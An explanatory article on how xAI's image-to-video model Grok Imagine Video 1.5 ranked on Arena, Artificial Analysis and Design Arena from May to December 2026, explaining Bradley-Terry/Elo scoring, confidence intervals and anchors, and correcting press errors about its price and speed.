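# How Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked on video-generation leaderboards

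## The model, the reported rankings and how votes become scores

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 is an AI model that turns a still image into a short video with sound. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in June 2026. Reports from around that time placed it first or second on several leaderboards, which rank video models by the votes of people who compare their output.

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first at the end of May on the image-to-video leaderboard of Arena, a public voting site formerly named LMArena. On 1 December 2026 it ranked 11th of 51 models (Arena, 2026). At least seven of the ten models above it joined the leaderboard after June, so newer competitors account for most of the fall.

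The reports also mention two other sites, Artificial Analysis and Design Arena. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks video models by the votes of screened evaluators. Design Arena, a voting site by Arcada Labs, ranks models on design and media tasks. Most of the claims about Grok Imagine Video 1.5 concern image-to-video, which means generating a video from a starting image, usually with a text prompt describing what should happen. Text-to-video, which starts from a prompt alone, has separate leaderboards.

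### The model and its releases

xAI opened a preview on 3 June through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. In the announcement, xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), the company described the inputs as one still image and a prompt. The image becomes the first frame. The prompt can cover the camera movement, the pacing and the sound, and the user also sets the resolution and length of the clip. The output went up to 720p (1280 by 720 pixels). xAI said that the model keeps the detail and lighting of the image, so that the video continues the picture instead of reinterpreting it. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* repeats this description on xAI's word.

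The cloud company Cloudflare, which offered the preview to its customers, gave more exact limits in *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*. It said a clip could last from 1 to 15 seconds, at 480p or 720p, in seven aspect ratios, including square, widescreen and upright. It also listed editing and extending existing videos, features that xAI had not announced for the preview.

The general release followed on 16 June, when xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) introduced two models. Video 1.5 moved from preview to general availability on the API, and Video 1.5 Fast, a quicker model, went to the Grok website and the iOS and Android apps. xAI said that sound effects, background noise and speech are generated in the same pass as the picture, which helps them match the action. The company also claimed fewer distortions over the length of a clip and more believable weight and momentum than in the previous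 Grok model.

At release, the model's main limit was still its maximum resolution of 720p, as WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* (2026) noted on 18 June. By July, Vercel's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a product page for software developers, also listed 1080p. On 1 August, xAI's documentation added text-to-video and "reference-to-video", in which pictures guide the clip's content but don't serve as its first frame, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to that documentation. The June rankings therefore cover a narrower product than the one xAI sells under the same name at the end of the year.

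### Which version the leaderboards ranked

Arena announced the model's first place on 31 May, three days before the API preview and sixteen days before the general release. Arena could do this because it also tests unreleased models. According to its *FAQ*, developers may submit a model before launch, and voters see it under a codename. If the developer later releases the model and it meets Arena's requirements, its score appears on the public board under its official name.

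Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* commits the site to listing a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. If people cast those votes before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena introduced this label in September 2025, explaining that scores may shift once the model is public. Under these rules, the first-place ranking on 31 May was based on a preliminary score.

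Arena also requires a model to be publicly available no later than two weeks after its score appears. The general release on 16 June missed that deadline by two days, but the API preview fell well within the two weeks and presumably satisfied the rule.

Votes on the early version most likely still count towards the released model's score. Tech Dev Notes recorded that on 17 June xAI dropped the word "preview" from the model's name throughout its documentation without changing the price or usage limits, which looks like a change of label. Arena promises to remove a model from the board if the released version differs from the one it tested, and its December board has a single entry for 1.5. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no removal or reset of that entry up to 26 October, although it lists such steps for other models. In July, for instance, Arena restricted the scores of the language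 model Claude Fable 5 on four boards to votes from 1 July onwards.

Arena's changelog lists no reset, but it also has no entry for the day Grok Imagine Video 1.5 joined the image-to-video board, so a reset could have gone unlogged. xAI did not specify in either announcement whether the preview and the release are identical. Accounts also differ on what happened to the preview. Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that xAI discontinued it when the official version arrived, while Vercel kept both names in its catalogue and recommended the stable one for production work.

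Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* lists the winning entry as "Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview", so Design Arena's early ranking was of the preview. Artificial Analysis had one entry for 1.5 on its August board, *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The entry had the released model's name but a release date of May 2026, earlier than either of xAI's announcements.

The entries also differ in resolution. Arena labels its entry "720p", so its ranking covers that setting even though customers can now choose 1080p. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis generates clips at 1080p or the closest resolution a model supports, which for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was 720p in June.

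Neither Arena nor Artificial Analysis has an image-to-video entry named Video 1.5 Fast, so the rank of the model people use in the Grok app is unknown. It may be close to Video 1.5 in quality, but the votes don't measure that.

### From votes to scores

These rankings are based on pairwise votes. A judge sees two videos made by different models from the same input, without the models' names, and picks the better one. Arena shows the names right after the vote. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not affect the ranking.

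A simple percentage of wins would be a poor way to rank the models, because they do not all face the same opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak rivals may well be worse than a model that wins 50% against the strongest. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, allows for this. It gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the two strengths involved:

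P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three votes in four.

Leaderboards usually show these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A score R on that scale stands for a strength of 10^(R/400). Putting this into the first formula and dividing the top and bottom by A's strength gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores are each expected to win half the time. A 100-point lead raises the expected win rate to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

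The leads at the top of the video boards are much smaller. KOCPC's *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Tops Global Rankings* (2026) reported a gain of 52 points over the previous Grok video model. With R_B - R_A at -52, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(-52/400)), or about 0.574, so voters who compare the two models should prefer the new one about 57% of the time. This is a real improvement, but a viewer who saw only a handful of pairs could easily miss it. After its fall to 11th place, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was 57 points behind the leader in December, but by the same arithmetic voters should still prefer it in about 42% of direct comparisons.

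For any proposed set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each recorded vote. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the scores that make this likelihood highest. In the plain form of the method, the number of wins these scores predict for each model against the opponents it met equals the number it actually had. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one.

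Arena, then named LMArena, published its code for this calculation as a software package, Arena-Rank, which the company said powers all of the site's leaderboards. The package includes an adjustment for models that have taken part in fewer comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses the same basic method. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, it fits all votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model, shows the result on an Elo scale and recomputes the ratings every hour.

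Fitting all votes at once differs from chess rating, which adjusts the two players' ratings slightly after each game and never revisits old games. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) compares the two approaches. Ratings updated after each result adapt when the competitors change, but they never converge. A fit to the whole record converges on the competitors' true strengths, provided those strengths are fixed. A video model's strength is fixed as long as the developer doesn't change the model. If xAI changed the model without renaming it, the fit would combine votes on the old and new versions.

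### Anchors, intervals and rank ranges

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate. A board therefore needs a fixed point before it can assign scores. One common choice is an anchor, a model whose score the board's operator fixes, often at 1,000.

A score is also an estimate, so it comes with a confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the model's score given how many votes it has. Arena and Artificial Analysis both use 95% intervals, meaning that if the voting were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true score. More votes make the interval narrower. The following board is an invented example, with Model D as the anchor.

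| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,060 | 1,050 to 1,070 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,045 | 1,033 to 1,057 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,030 | 1,022 to 1,038 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1,000 | fixed | 4 | 4 |

The last column follows the "rank spread" rule, which Arena introduced in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. No other interval lies entirely above 1,057, the top of model B's interval, so B's best rank is 1. The intervals of A and C both extend above 1,033, the bottom of B's interval, so B's worst rank is 3. The votes don't establish whether A or B is better, although the board has to list one of them first.

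Arena treats two models as tied if their rank ranges overlap, even if their score intervals don't. In the invented board, A and C would count as tied because both could be second, although every score in A's interval is higher than every score in C's. Comparing two particular models by their score intervals is therefore safer than comparing them by their rank ranges.

On Arena's image-to-video board of 6 March 2026, three months before the release of 1.5, the previous Grok model ranked first at 1,404 ± 6, ahead of two Google models at 1,402 ± 12 and 1,395 ± 11 (Arena, 2026). The Grok model's interval began at 1,398, and the Google models' intervals reached 1,414 and 1,406, so the Grok model's rank range was 1 to 3. Intervals tend to be wider when a model has fewer votes. The Grok model had more than 66,000 votes, while a Luma AI model on the same board with about 1,600 had an interval of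 ± 19.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. Artificial Analysis cautions that its intervals treat every vote as independent, so they may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt tend to agree. On its newest overall leaderboards, the company calculates rank ranges by simulating the full leaderboard, while Arena compares the ends of the intervals. A range of "1 to 3" therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing on both sites.

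### Why scores from two boards cannot be compared

If the operator of the invented board made C the anchor instead of D, every score would drop by 30 points. A would go from 1,060 to 1,030, even though the votes were the same.

Something similar happened to Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on Artificial Analysis' board for videos with sound. Its score fell from 1,111 in August to 1,067 in October, on the version of the board named in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, but the anchor had changed from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro to Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a model by the Chinese company KlingAI. The Grok model's lead over Kling, which had 1,072 points in August, grew from 39 points to 67, raising its expected win rate against Kling from about 56% to about 60%. Over the same period, the Grok model's rank fell from fourth to ninth.

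Correcting for the anchor does not make the two versions fully comparable, because the scores also depend on which votes the company counts, and the October score was based on fewer votes than the August one. Scores from different sites are even less comparable. Each site has its own judges, who watch videos made from a different set of prompts, and a model may do well with one set and less well with another. A lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of 57% on any board with this scale, but only among that board's judges and on its prompts. Even within Artificial Analysis, the same Grok model had 1,111 points in August on the board with sound and 1,328 on the board without. The company keeps the votes for the two boards in separate pools, so the 217-point difference does not measure the effect of sound.

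Press coverage in June mixed such numbers up. KOCPC reported that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis at "1404 ±6", but that is the score the previous Grok model had on Arena in March. WinBuzzer reported a score of around 1,330 on the "Image-to-Video Arena". On Arena's board, that would have put the new model about 70 points below its predecessor's March score. The figure fits Artificial Analysis's board for silent video much better. The names are easy to confuse because Artificial Analysis calls its own voting site the Video Arena.

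## The rival models, their prices and their speed

In the spring of 2026, shortly before Grok Imagine Video 1.5 appeared, two new Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, held the top two places on the video leaderboards of both Arena and Artificial Analysis, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. Google and the Chinese company Kuaishou also had competing models, while OpenAI had just decided to leave the market.

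### The rivals in June

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 in China first, and Artificial Analysis dates the release to March. The model accepts text, up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. It generates 4 to 15 seconds of video with sound at up to 720p, the same maximum length and resolution that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 had in June. ByteDance later added the model to its video-editing app CapCut for paying users in much of the world. The CapCut version blocks input images that contain real faces.

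Alibaba develops two separate lines of video models, HappyHorse and Wan. HappyHorse-1.0 reached the leaderboards in early April, while Alibaba was testing it with a closed group of users, and HappyHorse-1.1 followed in June. Artificial Analysis dates Wan 2.7 to April, but Arena didn't add the model's image-to-video version until 23 June, a week after xAI's general release of Video 1.5.

Google's main model was Veo 3.1, which had been on Arena's video boards since October 2025. Artificial Analysis gives its release date as January 2026, probably because of a later update. Google's *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* announced vertical video and upscaling to 1080p and 4K for the same model. The first video model in Google's newer Gemini Omni line, Gemini Omni Flash, came out in May and joined Arena's text-to-video board on 11 June.

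KlingAI, which belongs to the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, released Kling 3.0 in February. It sells the model in a 720p "Standard" and a 1080p "Pro" version, which Artificial Analysis ranks separately.

### The models that came later

Five more rivals joined Arena's image-to-video board in the month from 3 August to 2 September:

- MiniMax H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, on 3 August. MiniMax publishes the model's weights, so other people can download it and run it themselves.
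- FLUX 3, from Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its image generators, on 13 August.
- Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's successor to 2.0, on 17 August.
- Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, from Google, on 27 August.
- Wan 3.0, from Alibaba, on 2 September.

By October all five were also on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for image-to-video with sound, where they all ranked above Video 1.5. Two more of the models above it, MiniMax H3 Max and FLUX 3 Max, came out in August and October respectively. Of the eight models above it, only Seedance 2.0 was already available when xAI released Video 1.5.

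### OpenAI and the end of Sora

OpenAI announced in the week of 25 March that it would discontinue Sora, its video generator. Musk responded that xAI was "doubling down" on video and that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* summarised reports that OpenAI had moved computing power to coding and business products. Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, and the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run.

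OpenAI's shutdown of Sora took six months. *Sora 2*, a page in the company's developer documentation, gives 24 September as the day the Sora 2 models and their API went offline. Developers could therefore still buy Sora videos when Video 1.5 came out in June, so it was reasonable to want to compare the two.

Neither Arena nor Artificial Analysis appears to have made that comparison for image-to-video. Arena's changelog shows that Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro joined the text-to-video board on 14 October 2025, but it doesn't show any Sora model joining the image-to-video board. Artificial Analysis had no Sora model on its image-to-video board with sound in August, when the Sora API was still running. Sora 2 Pro accepted images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro*, so Sora's abilities don't explain its absence.

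The two sites did compare Sora with the previous Grok model in text-to-video. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June, Sora 2, Sora 2 Pro and the older Grok were within eight points of one another, with intervals of ± 9, so the votes did not establish which was best. Video 1.5 could not appear on that board because it still needed a starting image.

On 31 July, xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) introduced text-to-video for Grok Imagine Video 1.5. xAI described the mode as pairing its image generator with image-to-video, so a prompt first produces a picture, which the video model then animates. On 5 September, Arena added an entry called "grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent" to its text-to-video board, nineteen days before Sora went offline. Voters may have compared that entry with Sora a few times, but those votes would concern a different task and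 would come three months too late to support anything written in June.

OpenAI does not seem to have released another video model since. It tells developers that the old API has no one-to-one replacement. Arena added two new OpenAI image generators in September but no OpenAI video model up to 26 October. Artificial Analysis listed no OpenAI model on its October image-to-video board.

### The mistaken price of $4.20 a minute

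Several reports in June said that Video 1.5 cost $4.20 a minute. For example, StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a TechTimes article, gave that price for 720p video.

xAI charges for each second of video it generates, at a rate that depends on the resolution. For the previous model, xAI's *grok-imagine-video* lists $0.05 a second at 480p and $0.07 at 720p. Sixty seconds at $0.07 comes to exactly $4.20. For Video 1.5, xAI charges $0.08 at 480p and $0.14 at 720p, so a minute at 720p costs $8.40, twice as much.

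The higher price was already in place when the mistaken reports appeared. On 10 June, six days before the general release, The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) reported both rates from xAI's model page. xAI also charges $0.01 for the starting image, up from $0.002. A six-second 720p clip therefore costs about $0.85 with Video 1.5, up from $0.42.

The "86% lower" in StreamingMeme's headline depends on the old price too. Sora 2 Pro cost $30 a minute, and $4.20 is 86% less. At $8.40, the saving is 72%. The $4.20 and $30 prices also appear in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article about the previous model, Grok Imagine 1.0. That article also compares Grok's price with Veo 3.1's, so the June comparison with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 was most likely made for version 1.0 and applied to 1.5 by mistake.

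RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) caught this error and correctly traced $4.20 to the original Grok Imagine. But it wrongly said that xAI charged $0.08 a second for Video 1.5 at any resolution, and that the $0.14 rate appeared on no xAI documentation page. xAI's model page shows $0.08 as the headline price and lists the rates for each resolution further down, which may explain the mistake. RCTV's figure of $4.80 a minute is right only for 480p.

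The claim that Grok beat these rivals on quality was only partly true even of version 1.0. At its launch, Artificial Analysis ranked it first in text-to-video and image-to-video, ahead of Veo 3.1. Arena also ranked it first in image-to-video, but fourth in text-to-video, narrowly behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro.

At the correct price of $8.40 a minute, Video 1.5 was much cheaper than the most expensive models in June, but not the cheapest. Artificial Analysis then listed Veo 3.1 at $24.00 a minute, nearly three times as much. DeepLearning.AI had earlier given a price of $12 for a preview of Veo 3.1. The standard Sora 2 cost $6.00 and Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cost $4.80. Veo 3.1 Fast cost $9.00 according to Artificial Analysis, but $6.00 at the rate RCTV gave.

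Artificial Analysis listed no price for the two strongest rivals on its June text-to-video board, marking Seedance 2.0 "No API available" and HappyHorse-1.0 "Coming soon". Customers could get Seedance 2.0 through other companies, such as Higgsfield, which charged $0.30 a second, or $18 a minute. But developers who wanted to buy directly from the maker had fewer models to choose from in June than the board ranked, which probably made Grok look like better value than it did a few months later.

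### Why the listed price rose to $15.00

In August, Artificial Analysis listed Video 1.5 at $8.40 a minute and the previous Grok model at $4.20. In October it listed Video 1.5 at $15.00. A move from 720p to 1080p explains the whole increase. xAI added native 1080p on 31 July and charges $0.25 a second for it, or $15.00 a minute. The 720p rate is $0.14 a second, as in June.

Under its methodology, Artificial Analysis lists the price per minute of video at the settings it tests, using 1080p where the maker offers it. The August leaderboard still showed the 720p price although 1080p was already on sale, so Artificial Analysis evidently updated the figure later. The price of 720p video was no higher in October than in June.

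The table compares the prices that Artificial Analysis listed in August and October on its leaderboards for image-to-video with sound. The release dates also come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Maker | Released | August, $ per minute | October, $ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (previous model) | xAI | January 2026 | 4.20 | not on the board |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | January 2026 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
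| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | KlingAI | February 2026 | 20.16 | 10.08 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | March 2026 | 9.07 | 22.45 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | April 2026 | 13.20 | 14.40 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | May 2026 | 8.40 | 15.00 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | May 2026 | 6.00 | not on the board |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | Alibaba | June 2026 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | July 2026 | 7.80 | 4.80 |
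| FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | July 2026 | not on the board | 17.40 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | July 2026 | not on the board | 34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | August 2026 | not on the board | 9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | August 2026 | not on the board | 12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | MiniMax | August 2026 | not on the board | 5.76 |
| FLUX 3 Max | Black Forest Labs | October 2026 | not on the board | 2.55 |

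Some of the other price changes may also reflect a different resolution. Artificial Analysis labelled Seedance 2.0 "720p" in August but not in October, when the listed price was about two and a half times as high. Kling's listed price halved while its label stayed the same, so that looks like a real price cut. The Kling model cost more than twice as much as Video 1.5 in August, but a third less than Video 1.5 in October.

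The October prices also cover different resolutions. MiniMax H3 is listed at 768p, FLUX 3 Max at 720p and Kling at 1080p. Artificial Analysis gives no resolution in the Grok entry's name, so its $15.00 price may be for sharper video than the clips evaluators compared.

Five of the eight models that ranked above Video 1.5 in October had a lower listed price. Three of them, MiniMax H3, MiniMax H3 Max and FLUX 3 Max, were also cheaper than Grok's 720p price of $8.40. Grok's price advantage in June was mainly over Veo 3.1, Sora 2 Pro and Kling, and by October newer models had overtaken Video 1.5 on both quality and price.

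### Generation speed

xAI's speed claim concerns Video 1.5 Fast, the model in the Grok apps. According to xAI, it makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, while the previous model took more than 40. xAI said this "almost doubles" the speed. Going from 40 seconds to 25 makes a model 1.6 times as fast, and a true doubling would require a starting point of 50 seconds, so the description is generous unless "more than 40" means well above 40. RCTV repeated the numbers but compared the Fast model with the Video 1.5 preview, whereas xAI had compared it with the previous model.

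xAI did not say what its 25 seconds includes. This matters because the time a customer waits has several parts, and the model's own computation is only one of them. Artificial Analysis starts its clock when it submits the request. The measured time then covers any wait in the provider's queue, the generation itself, the encoding of the video file and the download of the finished clip. For image-to-video, it also covers uploading the starting image if the provider can't fetch it from a web address. The published figure is the median over the past three days, so it can rise when a service is busy, even if the model hasn't changed.

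The length and resolution of the test clip also affect the result. Artificial Analysis' general methodology specifies a ten-second clip, at 1080p where possible, but the speed charts in its *Video Model Comparisons* are for a five-second clip at 720p. Neither length matches the six-second clip in xAI's claim.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reported that Artificial Analysis measured an average of 110.1 seconds per video for Grok Imagine 1.0, but did not give the length of the clips. That is more than two and a half times the roughly 40 seconds xAI gave for the same model. Longer clips, queues and downloads could all contribute to the difference. So could the way the model was accessed, since Artificial Analysis tests models through their APIs and xAI's claim was about its apps.

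By the same measurements, Grok Imagine 1.0 was in the middle of the field. Vidu Q2, a Chinese model, took 39.1 seconds, Kling 2.5 Turbo took 89.2, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 took 167.1 and Sora 2 Pro took 448.4. Most of these models now have successors, so the order is a poor guide to the speed of the current ones. xAI's figure of 25 seconds for Video 1.5 Fast also doesn't establish that it is faster than all of these models.

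OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to AI models, has measured the speed of the standard Video 1.5. The median time from submission to completion was 33.89 seconds, and the model produced a median of 9.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting. xAI's own claims convert to 14.4 seconds of video per minute for the Fast model and less than 9 for the previous model. The standard Video 1.5 therefore seems to run at about the speed xAI gave for its predecessor, with the large gain coming from the Fast model. The comparison is rough because OpenRouter's figures combine clips of different lengths and resolutions, and 1080p video probably takes longer to make.

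## Arena: public votes on users' own prompts

### How one vote works

On Arena, the people who judge the videos also supply the images and prompts. A user logs in, uploads an image and writes a prompt for animating it. Arena sends both to two models and shows the user the two clips without the models' names. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the names appear only after the user votes for the clip they prefer. If the user continues, Arena picks a new pair of models.

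Votes on clips made from an image count towards the image-to-video board, and votes on clips made from a prompt alone count towards the text-to-video board. Users give one overall preference and don't rate movement, sound or likeness to the image separately, so the scores don't show why people preferred one model's clips to another's.

Some models appear in these comparisons more often than others. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, allows the site to favour new and leading models when it picks a pair, and requires at least one of the two to be public already. Arena weights the votes to correct for this uneven sampling when it calculates the scores. Appearing more often shouldn't raise a model's score, but it does narrow the confidence interval sooner. A model's vote count is the number of comparisons it has taken part in (Arena, 2026), so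 each vote adds one to both models' counts.

### Changes to who votes and which votes count

Arena first ran its video comparisons on Discord, a chat platform, where community members could see each other's prompts and clips and vote on clips that someone else had requested. In January 2026 it opened video voting on its website, starting with 15 models. Arena warned that scores might change because web users would bring more languages and styles of prompt. From 21 January, the video boards combined the votes from Discord and the website.

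On 10 March, Arena announced that only the author of a prompt could vote on the resulting clips. Authors know what they had in mind, so they can judge whether a clip matches it. Earlier, other Discord users could also vote, but they had only the written prompt to go by and may have paid more attention to how good the clip looked. The drawback of the change is that each pair of clips now has only one judge, so Arena can't measure how much people disagree about it. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 joined after the change, so its votes should all come from prompt authors.

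Arena may also have removed some older votes around this time. Runway's only model on the image-to-video board had 7,506 votes on 6 March but 6,801 on a board from the autumn. The count for Pika's model fell from 9,453 to 8,635. Removing votes by people other than the prompt's author would explain this, although Arena's changelog doesn't mention it. Scores changed little, with Runway's rising by 5 points and Pika's by 3.

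Arena also filters the votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, such as those who seem to vote without regard to quality. On 13 January 2026 it started applying its other filters more consistently, including those for low-quality data and identity leaks (clues to which model made the output). It also began removing duplicate votes from the video boards that day. According to Arena, the rankings changed little, though they could shift more for models and boards with few votes.

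On 12 May, less than three weeks before the first-place announcement, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. It described corrections for bias in these votes only for the text, vision, search and document boards, so the change probably had little or no effect on video.

### First place on 31 May

Arena announced the result in a post on X, reproduced by traeai, a website that collects AI news. Arena called the model's 52-point gain over the previous Grok model "massive" and said the new model had surpassed "the best video models Seedance-2.0 and HappyHorse". The result returned xAI to first place, which its previous model had held in March, before the two Chinese models arrived.

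The text of the post didn't give the scores. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a page on the AI tool review site Aibestat, listed the new model at 1,473 from more than 5,500 votes and Seedance 2.0 at 1,467. The page is not very reliable, since it gets the model's 720p price wrong, but these scores fit well with those on Arena's later boards. Arena has released its leaderboard history as a public dataset, so anyone should be able to check the figures for that day.

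A lead of 6 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. Neither the post nor the review page gives the confidence intervals needed to judge whether the lead exceeded the uncertainty, but other entries with similar vote counts suggest a plausible size. Google's Gemini Omni Flash had 5,373 votes on 23 June and an interval of ± 11. On the autumn board, a model with 6,488 votes had an interval of ± 8, and one with 5,462 had ± 16. Seedance 2.0 had an interval of ± 10 on 23 June.

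On 31 May, the range for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 would have been 1,462 to 1,484 with a margin of ± 11, and the range for Seedance 2.0 would have been 1,457 to 1,477 with a margin of ± 10. These ranges overlap for most of their length. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(11² + 10²), or about 15 points. Grok's lead was therefore 6 ± 15, a range from a 9-point deficit to a 21-point lead. Even with the narrower ± 8 for Grok, the uncertainty would be about 13 points, roughly twice the lead.

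Given the votes and the assumptions above, there was a nearly 80% chance that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was better than Seedance 2.0. That is not enough to establish that it was better, so "tied for first" would have been a fair description.

The other two comparisons in the post had much stronger support. HappyHorse-1.0 scored 1,444 in the spring and again on 23 June. If its score was about the same on 31 May, the Grok model led it by 29 points, for an expected win rate of 54%, and their intervals did not overlap. The Grok model led its predecessor by 52 points, and the predecessor's interval was only about ± 5.

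### Third place and the preliminary tag in June

The model did not stay first for long. Agentpedia (2026), a website for software developers, copied the top of Arena's image-to-video board of 23 June, one week after the general release:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,474 ± 10 | 81,746 | no |
| 2 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,469 ± 11 | 5,373 | yes |
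| 3 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview | 1,466 ± 5 | 44,400 | yes |
| 4 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,444 ± 10 | 61,051 | no |

The three leading intervals overlapped, so the Grok model's rank range was 1 to 3. Its listed rank had dropped two places in just over three weeks, but the votes still didn't show that either rival was better. Reports ranking it first or third were therefore based on much the same results.

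The table also confirms that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 carried the preliminary tag in June. This fits Arena's rule for tagging models that collected votes before their public release. Agentpedia attributes the tag to too few votes, which may be true for Gemini Omni Flash, but the Grok model had more than 44,000 votes and an interval half as wide as Seedance 2.0's.

Arena's policy also requires the developer of a model listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it plans to sell. If xAI followed the rule, the preview that people voted on was the same model that customers got on 16 June.

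Arena's overall score averages over many prompts, so it can hide large differences on particular ones. Agentpedia describes a test in which a creator called Alpha Mom gave four models the same bridge-jump stunt and ranked Seedance 2.0 first, Gemini Omni Flash second, Kling 3.0 third and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 last. On Arena, Kling 3.0 scored in the 1,350s, more than 100 points below the Grok model, so voters there should prefer Grok to Kling in about 65% of direct comparisons. One person's ranking on one stunt is weak evidence about the models in general, but someone who mostly makes action scenes could reasonably give it some weight.

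### The board of 1 December

By 1 December, Arena's image-to-video board had 51 models and 2,699,223 votes, about twice as many as on 23 June. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,510 points, and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 was eleventh with 1,453. The table converts each gap in points into the share of direct comparisons that the Grok model should win.

| Rank | Model | Score | Expected win rate of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | Joined the board |
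|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,510 | 42% | after mid-September |
| 2 | Kling 4.0 | 1,498 | 44% | November |
| 3 | MiniMax H3 | 1,495 | 44% | 3 August |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,495 | 44% | 17 August |
| 5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,488 | 45% | 27 August |
| 6 | Wan 3.0 | 1,483 | 46% | 2 September |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,479 | 46% | before 31 May |
| 8 | SkyReels V4 | 1,477 | 47% | after mid-September |
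| 9 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,466 | 48% | by 23 June |
| 10 | HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 | 1,457 | 49% | September |
| 11 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,453 | – | by 31 May |
| 12 | FLUX 3 | 1,451 | 50% | 13 August |
| 13 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,443 | 51% | before 31 May |
| 14 | Wan 2.7 | 1,429 | 53% | 23 June |
| 15 | Grok Imagine Video (previous model, 720p) | 1,410 | 56% | 4 February |

Newer models account for nine of the ten places Grok Imagine Video 1.5 lost, and without them it would be second. Eight of the ten models above it joined this board after June. A ninth, Gemini Omni Flash, most likely joined in June, since Arena added it to the text-to-video board on the 11th. Only Seedance 2.0 was already there on 31 May.

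Most of them overtook it within a few weeks. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from a Chinese technology news site, noted on 7 September that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 had debuted in the top three. It also reminded readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. On an undated autumn board, from 14 September or later, Arena gave Wan 3.0 a score of 1,480 ± 11 from 3,442 votes and a rank range of 1 to 6, so its exact position was unclear. However, the lower end of its interval, 1,469, was above the upper end of Grok Imagine Video 1.5's, 1,460.

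That autumn board lists makers without model names and calls xAI "SpaceXAI", but the scores and vote counts identify the entries. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked eighth, with 1,456 ± 4 points from 137,459 votes and a rank range of 6 to 9.

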